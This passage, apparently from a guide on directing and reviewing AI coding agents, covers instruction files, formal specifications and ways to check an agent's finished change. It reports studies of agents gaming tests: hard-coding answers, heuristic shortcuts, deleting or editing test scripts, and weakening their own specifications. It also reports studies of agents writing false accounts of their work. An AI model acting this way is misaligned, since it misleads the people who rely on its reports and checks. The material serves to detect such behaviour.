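Success rates only partly measure how well such a file serves its purpose. The tests for the 138 new tasks checked behaviour set out in the task description, which a model had already rewritten to be detailed and precise. The file could therefore add little, and a rule about which packaging tool to use would hardly affect the result. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only instructions that the repository doesn't already provide, such as unusual conventions.

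*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result with newer models, in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Khatri examined the near misses and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. In one case, the tests required the code to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent's code retried after a failure. The study is too small to detect a modest benefit, and would have missed even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time.

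One file did change how an agent worked. It warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code then ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67. This is weak evidence because it covers only five tasks, but the warning gave the agent a fact it could otherwise have learned only by sitting through a full run.

### Rules in real commits

Agents follow some standing rules much more consistently than others. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 such rules against commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in real projects. The agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit, 8.3% in some, and 37.3% in none. Compliance averaged 63.6% for rules about implementation details and 49.2% for rules about testing.

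These figures are rough. The researchers had a language model write a script to check each rule, and only 67 of the 94 scripts they inspected by hand were correct. The most common error was to treat an example in a rule as the only acceptable answer, which makes a rule look broken when the agent has followed it. Many scripts also reported compliance for commits unrelated to the rule, so any such commit that the researchers failed to filter out raised the figure. Voria and colleagues think their results are more likely to overstate compliance than to understate it. For 26.3% of the rules, there was only one relevant commit, so the score could only be 0% or 100%. Even among rules with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were at one extreme or the other.

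The scripts could check only rules that leave a trace in the files. "Run the linter before committing" is a clear instruction, but a commit doesn't show whether the agent obeyed it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, a system that turns rules from AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

An instruction file can also have too much influence. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a line telling the agent to use `print()` for progress messages. The line is worded as a command but records how the code looked when somebody wrote it, so it becomes wrong if the project later switches to a logging library. Claude Code tells the model that the file's instructions override default behaviour, while the model sees the current code only as tool output.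 According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of choices unless the researchers added a sentence to correct this.

### What happens as rules multiply

Even if every rule is correct, a model becomes less likely to follow all of them as the list grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as including or avoiding a word. A program checked whether each essay followed each rule. The table shows how often three of the models followed every rule.

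| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

A model can score zero on keeping every rule and still be accurate on each one. If it keeps each of 80 rules with probability 0.96, independently of the others, it has only about a 4% chance of keeping them all (0.96⁸⁰ ≈ 0.04). But accuracy per rule also falls as rules are added. If Sonnet 5 had kept its accuracy from the 10-rule essays, it would have obeyed all 40 rules about 77% of the time (0.938⁴), but it did so only 23.8% of the time.

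Each additional rule therefore has a cost, which can be set against its benefit. Let S(n) be the chance that the model keeps all n stated rules, and let p be the chance that it would make some further choice correctly without being told. If the two are independent, leaving the choice out gives complete success with probability p × S(n), and stating it gives S(n + 1). It is worth stating when

S(n + 1) / S(n) > p

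For Sonnet 5, this ratio averages about 0.98 per rule between 10 and 20 rules, and about 0.94 between 20 and 40. On these figures, a choice that the model would get right 95% of the time without being told is worth adding to a list of 15 rules but not to one of 30. A choice it would get right half the time is worth adding to either list.

The exact thresholds won't carry over to software, because an essay has to satisfy every rule at once, while most coding jobs involve only some of a project's rules. The study also hasn't been peer reviewed. But the files that Voria and colleagues collected contained 24 candidate instructions on average, so a person who writes a short request may still be sending the agent a long list of instructions.

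Research on code suggests the same, though it tested older models. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on line length 99% of the time when that was its only style rule, but 20% of the time when it had five others to follow as well. Claude 3.5 fell from 97% to 2%. The models could still write working programs, so a check that only runs the program would miss the decline.

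*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that models given many rules mostly leave requirements out. Reminders help. In one of these experiments, repeating all the requirements at the end of a long conversation raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points. A person can get some of this benefit by asking the agent to reread the requirements before it finishes.

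The layout of the rules seems to matter much less. Eliav found no format that consistently worked best across models. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the structure of the instruction file, which had no detectable effect in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, according to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. Deleting a rule is likely to help more than moving it under a better heading.

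### When a specification becomes code

An older objection to adding detail is that it eventually defeats the purpose of using ordinary language. Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that a document precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to become code, or something very like it.

Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification for it and invites people to have an agent build their own version. Gonzalez points out that the document contains lists of database fields, a start-up routine in pseudocode, and formulas such as this one for the delay before retry number n:

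delay = min(10,000 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, maximum) milliseconds

She asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. The specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation, and filling the remaining gaps would have brought it closer to that length. She adds that YAML, a common format for configuration files, has an extremely detailed specification and a set of conformance tests, yet most implementations don't follow it fully.

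Gonzalez quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who made the underlying argument in "On the Foolishness of 'Natural Language Programming'" in the late 1970s. Dijkstra argued that having machines accept ordinary language wouldn't simply shift work from people to machines, because the total amount of work isn't fixed. Communicating across an interface is itself work, and a poor interface can add work on both sides. His example was mathematics, which he said got stuck as long as it relied on words and advanced once people designed symbols for it.

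How far this applies to a request depends on how many different results the person would accept. With Symphony's default maximum of five minutes, the formula gives delays of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then five minutes each time. Someone who only wants the program to retry a broken service less often could write "wait longer after each failure, up to five minutes" and accept any formula that fits. The formula matters only if something else depends on those exact delays, and then Gonzalez is right that the sentence has to contain as much information as the code. Her experiment is a single attempt in one language, so it doesn't show whether the fault was in the document or the agent.

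The usual reply is that the agent also has the existing code to work from. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that this code can supply much of the specification if it has explicit names, strong types and helpful error messages. In the sales service, `load_sales` determines where the figures come from, `to_csv` determines the file format, and `show_report` shows how the project writes its addresses. A short request can leave these details out.

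The Bun port supports both sides. Sumner's request was short, but the specification behind it was the entire Zig program.

Neither side thinks an agent can supply what only the person knows. For example, an agent can't tell from the code, however well named, whether managers may export an unfinished month. The two sides disagree mostly about how much of a typical job depends on such knowledge, and that amount will differ between a new product and a small change to a mature one.

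O'Reilly therefore recommends different amounts of detail for different work. A small task needs the goal, a few examples, the things to leave out and clear acceptance criteria. Data conversions and similar predictable work justify more detail because they are easy to test, while exploratory work justifies less. Several agents passing work to one another need the most, since each will treat the last one's mistakes as fact. The article offers no measurements for these recommendations. It also advises people to delete prose that only repeats the code once the code exists, which would prevent the problem with outdated files. It recommends keeping the business reasons and safety limits, because code expresses them badly.

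### Preconditions, postconditions and the sorting example

A formal specification states in mathematical terms what a program must do. For a single function, it usually has two parts. The precondition P is what must be true of the input, and the caller is responsible for it. The postcondition Q is what must be true of the output, and the function is responsible for that. The standard notation for a program C is

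{P} C {Q}

which reads: if P holds when C starts and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. (A separate argument has to show that C finishes.) A test checks this for the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every input that satisfies P.

Take a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. It should accept any list, so the precondition is empty. The obvious postcondition is that the output is in order. For an output b of length m, that means

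b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₘ

*The Specification Spectrum*, an article on ways to make programming requests more exact, uses this condition to illustrate property-based testing. In this method, a tool generates many random inputs and checks that some general property holds for each. A compact version of the check is:

```python
def in_order(b):
    return all(x <= y for x, y in zip(b, b[1:]))
```

The following function passes on every input:

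```python
def my_sort(a):
    return []
```

An empty list has no neighbouring items, so nothing in it is out of order. The article presents the property as an improvement on two ordinary tests, one of which requires that 1, 3, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. Either test would have rejected the empty list, so it is better to keep both alongside the property.

Several natural repairs still leave a gap. The table shows a wrong answer that each one allows for the input 3, 1, 3.

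| Postcondition | Wrong answer it allows |
|---|---|
| In order | an empty list |
| In order, and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, with the same distinct values as the input | 1, 3 |
| In order, as long as the input, with the same distinct values | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, and a permutation of the input | none |

A permutation of a list contains the same items the same number of times, in any order. Writing count(v, a) for the number of times v appears in a, the missing clause is

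count(v, b) = count(v, a) for every value v

This clause isn't enough on its own either, because returning the input unchanged satisfies it. Together, the two clauses allow exactly one answer for any list of whole numbers. The smallest item must come first, then the smallest of those remaining, and so on.

This is a counterexample to the strongest form of Gonzalez's claim. The two clauses determine the output completely but leave the programmer to choose among dozens of methods. They don't cover everything a person might care about. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order meets the specification but could need 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, attempts for a list of 20 items. And if the items are rows of sales sorted by amount, two rows with equal amounts can appear in either order, so a manager who expects them to stay in date order needs a third clause.

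### Proving a sort correct

Here is a simple sorting program with its conditions as comments:

```python
def insert(x, s):
    # requires: s is in order
    # ensures: the result is in order and
    #          is a permutation of [x] + s
    if not s or x <= s[0]:
        return [x] + s
    return [s[0]] + insert(x, s[1:])

def my_sort(a):
    # requires: nothing
    # ensures: the result is in order and
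    #          is a permutation of a
    if not a:
        return []
    return insert(a[0], my_sort(a[1:]))
```

The proof begins with `insert` and uses induction, which means assuming the claim for shorter lists and showing that it then holds for the next length.

1. If `s` is empty, or `x` is no larger than its first item, the function puts `x` at the front. The rest was already in order, so the whole result is, and it contains exactly `x` and the items of `s`.
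2. Otherwise, the first item of `s` is smaller than `x`. The remaining items are in order and form a shorter list, so by assumption the inner call returns them and `x` in order. The first item of `s` is no larger than any of these, so putting it at the front keeps everything in order. Again, nothing has gone missing.

For `my_sort`, an empty list is already sorted. For a longer list, we assume that the function correctly sorts everything after the first item. That result is sorted, as `insert` requires, so `insert` returns a sorted permutation of the whole list. Both functions finish because each recursive call works on a shorter list.

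If a caller passes `insert` the number 3 and the list 5, 1, the function returns 3, 5, 1, which is out of order. The caller is at fault, because the precondition on `insert` requires a sorted list.

A machine can check proofs like this. Lean, for example, is a language for writing both programs and proofs, and it rejects any proof step that doesn't follow. The person then doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but still has to trust the checker, the system that runs the program, and above all the specification.

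The Python program above shows why the system matters. By default, Python stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls, so this version crashes on a list of 2,000 items. The proof contains no error, but the domain knowledge it relies on, Zave and Jackson's K, was wrong. It included the assumption that a call always returns, which is false for long lists in Python.

### What a proof would take in the sales service

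Formal specification suits exactly the clause that tests handle worst. "Nobody else can download the file from any address" becomes a statement about every user u and every address r:

if reply(u, r) contains sales figures, then u is a manager

A proof could establish this, which no number of trial downloads can, but it would need an exact description of the web framework, the login system and the database. *The Specification Spectrum* calls this the boundary problem, because a verified core must still interact with unverified outside components. It also describes a "specification inversion", in which a complete formal specification of an ordinary application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Most of the projects it lists as having benefited from Lean have tens of thousands of lines. The largest, Lean's own compiler, has 150,000 to 200,000 lines, and the Bun port was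 several times larger than that.

Types offer part of the benefit with much less work. A type limits what kind of value a piece of code accepts, and the compiler checks it before the program runs. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a function that multiplies two matrices and compiles only if their dimensions match. In a language that enforces types strictly, the sales service could have a `ManagerSession` type that only the login code can create, and `load_sales` could require a value of that type. The compiler would then reject any new address that read the sales figures without one, wherever the agent put it. This still assumes that the login code gives these values only to managers, but that code is short enough for a person to read.

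### Specifications and proofs from models

A proof assistant gives a model that writes proofs an unusually good check, because it rejects a wrong proof however convincing it sounds. *The Specification Spectrum* describes the current method as a loop in which the model proposes one small step, the proof assistant accepts or rejects it and reports what remains to be proved, and the model backtracks when necessary. The article gives no success rates, and it says that large verification projects benefit from language models but still require substantial manual work and careful guidance.

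The check doesn't cover the specification. If the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof, it can make the other two easier by weakening the specification. It could leave out the permutation clause or add a precondition that the input list is empty. Either way, `return []` meets the specification, and the proof takes one line. A precondition that no input can satisfy would make every program correct.

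Something close to this happened in the Android study by Li and colleagues. The model sometimes allowed too narrow a range of inputs, apparently by mistake, and the analysis tool then dismissed real bugs. In effect, the model had written a precondition that real callers don't satisfy.

### Checking a specification against intent

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what the person meant, because the intent isn't written down anywhere to compare it with, but there are several ways to find mistakes in it.

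The easiest check is to try the specification on examples with known answers. For the input [3, 1, 3], a sorting specification should accept [1, 3, 3] and reject [], [1, 3] and [1, 1, 3]. The wrong answers matter as much as the right one because only they can reveal that the specification is too weak. Trail of Bits did this with real code. Codex wrote search rules based on each project's past security flaws, and every rule had to flag the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. The rules then flagged 11 possible variants of those flaws across several projects.

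Someone can also try to satisfy the specification with a useless program, such as `return []`, and agents can help with this. O'Reilly suggests giving a draft to a second agent to check for contradictions, missing failure cases, and ways to pass the written criteria while violating the intent. Trail of Bits has Codex look for ways a lazy model could meet its own goal, then revise the goal before the run starts. Neither reports how many faults this finds. A reviewer from the same family of models as the author may well miss the same faults, just as ten attempts at a program can share the same wrong reading.

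A third method is to use the specification in a larger proof. If the sales service sorts the rows before exporting them, someone might want to prove that the total at the bottom of the file equals the total on the page. This follows from the permutation clause, because rearranging numbers doesn't change their sum. If the specification lacks that clause, the proof can't be completed, and the failed attempt helps show what is missing. The corresponding test for preconditions is to prove that ordinary inputs satisfy them, which would expose a sorting function that works only on empty lists.

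Finally, a person has to read the specification, so a short one is most valuable here. Almost anyone can understand "in order, and a permutation of the input" once the terms are explained, but few people would read a formal model of a web framework closely enough to notice an error. All these methods work best on requirements that somebody has already at least partly thought of. A specification could state that the file contains exactly the chosen month's sales, and a proof could establish that it does, but the accounts department would still object if a manager exported the current month before the month had ended.

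## Judging the finished change

The agent has stopped and reported that managers can download their sales data. It worked on a new branch, as requested, so the person can review the whole change before it reaches the shops. Reviewing a change of this size involves five steps and takes a few minutes.

### Five steps for `export_report`

The first two steps need one command each:

```text
git diff --stat main...HEAD
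git diff main...HEAD -- tests conftest.py pytest.ini
```

The first command lists every file the agent has changed on the branch. The second shows its changes to the tests and to two files that control how the tests run. Neither shows uncommitted work, so `git status` should report a clean working tree first.

1. **Compare the files changed with the files the goal needed.** A download link needs changes to the file that defines the addresses, the template for the report page and a new test file. Any other file on the list needs an explanation. A missing file matters too. If the agent only called the function at start-up, or only wrote a test, the template won't be there. Deleting `check_role` doesn't add a file to the list, because it sits beside the addresses, so the person should also read the lines removed from that file.
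2. **Confirm that the agent left the checks alone.** The safest way is to copy the old tests back over the branch and run them again. The saved copy of the report page has no link in it, so the test that compares the two should now fail. If it passes, the code is showing the test a different page from the one managers see.
3. **Run an input that reaches the function as intended.** Log in to staging as a manager, open a month that the agent's tests don't use, and click the link. The file should contain that month's rows.
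4. **Run one that must still be refused.** Log in as a clerk and request the exact address that just worked for the manager. The reply should be 403 ("forbidden"), since a mistyped address also produces an error, but a different one. Then try an ordinary report page as the clerk, in case the agent protected the download and opened everything else.
5. **Read what the agent says it assumed.** If nobody settled whether managers may export the unfinished month, the agent has settled it, and the code will look equally correct either way.

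| Bad result | Where it shows |
|---|---|
| A test is the only caller | Step 1: only a test file changed |
| Call at start-up or in a branch that never runs | Step 1: the page is unchanged; step 3: there is no link |
| Existing test rewritten, or a special page for the test | Step 2 |
| Month fixed at January, or a fake function that returns an empty file | Step 3 |
| `check_role` deleted | Step 1, in the removed lines; step 4 |
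| Download address outside `/reports` | Step 4 |
| Unfinished month exported against company policy | Step 5 |

Step 4 tries only two addresses, so the person should also read the agent's list of every address that leads to `export_report`.

### Why the agent's account comes last

A person who reads the agent's report before examining the change will tend to look for what the report mentions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term *unfaithful reporting* for an agent's false or unsupported claims about its own actions and results. Such claims sometimes appear alongside real edits and passing checks, which makes them easy to believe.

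Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied a narrower problem, whether agents accurately describe the changes they make. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code. They compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent-written pull requests with the changes themselves and found a clear mismatch in 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly wrong, the most common fault was describing a change the agent hadn't made (45.4%), followed by leaving out significant changes (22.0%).

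The 1.7% figure is a rough estimate. It comes from a formula that compares the length of the description, the kinds of file it mentions and the type of task with the actual edits. On 600 hand-labelled examples, about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false, and it missed 45% of the real ones. The formula also doesn't check whether the code works.

So the account is good evidence of what the agent assumed, which may not be written down anywhere else, but it doesn't reliably show that the work is finished. Step 1 deals with the omissions.

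### Held-out tests, edit alarms and model judges

Someone with many changes to judge will want software to do some of the work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of detecting an agent that games its tests. They took 154 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and gave each agent a folder with the problem, a file for the solution, some test cases and the script that ran them. The agent could edit any of these. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per puzzle, without telling the agent.

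Nine of the puzzles were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem. The table shows the results for the other 145.

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
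| Test script changed | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Test script deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A heuristic solution passes many of the test cases without solving the problem, for example by searching small inputs properly and returning 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues count this as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking. On the nine ambiguous puzzles, Codex hard-coded answers on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two, although some of those puzzles were nearly impossible to pass any other way.

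By the published percentages, 70 of Claude Code's solutions to the 145 sound puzzles passed every visible test, but seven of those were hard-coded or heuristic. Held-out tests caught four of the seven. The other three were heuristics that happened to work on the held-out cases too. The held-out tests also failed two genuine solutions.

Edit detection did worse. It raised six alarms on the sound puzzles, all for Gemini, and all six submitted solutions were correct. Gemini seems to have deleted the script while tidying up. Edit detection also misses hard-coding, which leaves the test files untouched. An altered test in step 2 is therefore a reason to restore the test and run it again, but doesn't by itself show that the agent cheated.

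Having a language model read the problem and the final code was the most accurate method. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 real cases among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Both misses involved a puzzle with an incorrect test case that GPT-5 had not been shown. But the researchers examined by hand mainly the submissions that some method had flagged, so a trick that every method missed would not appear in these counts. The puzzles are also short, and Gabor and colleagues point out that judges in ImpossibleBench did much worse on SWE-bench than on puzzles like these.

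A small error rate can still produce many false alarms when gaming is rare. Suppose agents game the checks in 20 of 1,000 changes, and a judge catches five-sixths of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest work, as GPT-5 did here. It will flag about 17 gamed changes and 10 honest ones. Gabor and colleagues cite a false-alarm rate of 4.6% from METR's more complex tasks. At that rate, the judge would flag about 45 honest changes along with the same 17 gamed ones.

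### When a shortcut counts as an exploit

A person who follows up such an alarm has to decide what the agent was trying to do. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) had to decide this for 2,912 attempts at long engineering tasks. Fourteen models each made eight attempts at each of 26 tasks, with 4 to 18 hours per attempt. The models could test their work on the cases provided, and a separate program then scored it on hidden cases.

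Language models read every attempt, and people checked each finding that counted. An attempt counted as an exploit only if the agent had acted and the commands themselves showed that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended work. The agent's stated reasoning could support a finding but was never necessary, because requiring it would have penalised models that reveal much more of their reasoning than others.

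Commands are often ambiguous too. The audit left out 11 borderline cases and listed them separately. In one type of case, the agent ran its own measurements through an edited copy of a checker. It might have been trying to make the check easier to pass, or to print more detail while debugging.

Two attempts to speed up MicroPython, a small version of Python, show the difficulty. Gemini 4 Argon wrote special fast paths for the functions in the public examples, and the audit counted these as exploits. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter, and the paper discusses this as a failure to allow for unseen cases. Both agents tuned their work to the cases they could see. Programmers do this legitimately when they optimise for a known workload, so the verdict depends on how narrow the tuning is and what the task asked for.

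Under this rule, 38 attempts (1.3%) contained an exploit. Ten of those returned stored public examples in a design task. Cole and colleagues call this the least clear-cut kind of exploit, and excluding it lowers the rate to 1.0%. Tampering with the scoring never raised a score, because the scoring program used its own clean copies of the checking code. Copying the old tests back in step 2 protects against tampering in the same way. Eight exploits had earned some credit, and removing that credit changed no model's rank.

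The 1.3% figure includes only provable cases, so it is roughly a lower limit. The agents also couldn't reach the final tests, so the figure doesn't contradict the much higher rates METR found when o3 could see the scoring function.

Ordinary failure was far more common. About one software attempt in seven passed every check available to the agent but scored zero on the hidden workloads. Across the tasks that allowed a comparison, scores were 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, similar to the gap in SpecBench. When asked to forecast their hidden scores, the models overestimated them by 21 points on average. In half the runs, the model had named a risk that its work wouldn't generalise, but the forecasts in those runs were just as inflated.

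Asking agents to do more checking didn't improve their hidden scores. The researchers gave finished work on two tasks to new runs for another hour, and told half of the agents to test every change against the existing version. Those agents returned the work unchanged more often (18% against 3%), but they checked it with the same provided cases as before. This is why step 3 opens a month that the agent's tests don't use.

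### What maintainers reject

Code can also pass good tests without trickery and still be something the project doesn't want. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

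The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, even though the projects had merged all of them. A maintainer's decision evidently involves some taste or chance. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests.

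The maintainers rejected patches for three main kinds of reason. Some patches didn't fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The tests should have caught the first two kinds of fault. Behavioural tests can't measure the third, and the five steps don't cover it either. For example, an agent could meet every condition for `export_report` by duplicating the code that loads the sales, and the two copies would behave differently the first time somebody changed only one.

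METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Much of its improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, so the rejection rate for current models could well be lower.

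METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It found an exception in only one of the 27 problems it sampled, whereas OpenAI's audit found strict tests in many of the problems that models failed. If OpenAI is right, the assumption slightly understates how many of the models' patches maintainers would accept. It doesn't affect the finding that maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

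### When changes outnumber reviewers

All this takes attention, and agents produce changes faster than people can examine them. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

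| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, and reviewers approved most of the extra load without comment.

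He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that were merged as essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier work fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because people would have had to remove obviously broken code. Developers also followed AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features.

Neither rate measures how well people reviewed the code, though. Reviewers produce the merged share themselves, so it stays high if the code is good and also if they stop looking closely. The reverted share depends on somebody noticing a fault:

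share reverted = share faulty × chance that someone notices and reverts it

Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty and people catch and revert half of them, so 2% of all changes are reverted. If the faulty share doubles to 8% and people catch only a quarter, the reverted share is still 2%, but the share of changes that leave a fault in the product rises from 2% to 6%. A team may also repair a fault without reverting anything. And some faults give nobody a reason to complain. Even if clerks can open the sales figures, the download still works, the managers are happy, and the change counts as a success in both rates.

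The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, where people still reviewed AI-written changes. After allowing for size, author and month, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments on the work of four of the five agents it studied, although agents' changes merged faster than people's on average. It suggests that the fastest agent, Codex, may have received easier jobs.

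Records from public projects mostly suggest less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments that did exist. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged changes people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. These figures overstate how often changes go unread, because a maintainer can read a change without recording it. The trend may not be specific to AI code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request.

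A script can do some of the five steps, which leaves less for a person to check. On every change, it can list unexpected files and rerun the old tests, along with the tests that the manager can download and the clerk is refused. A person still has to read the lines removed around `check_role` and the agent's list of assumptions. A reviewer who approves a change without comment is most likely to have skipped these two parts.
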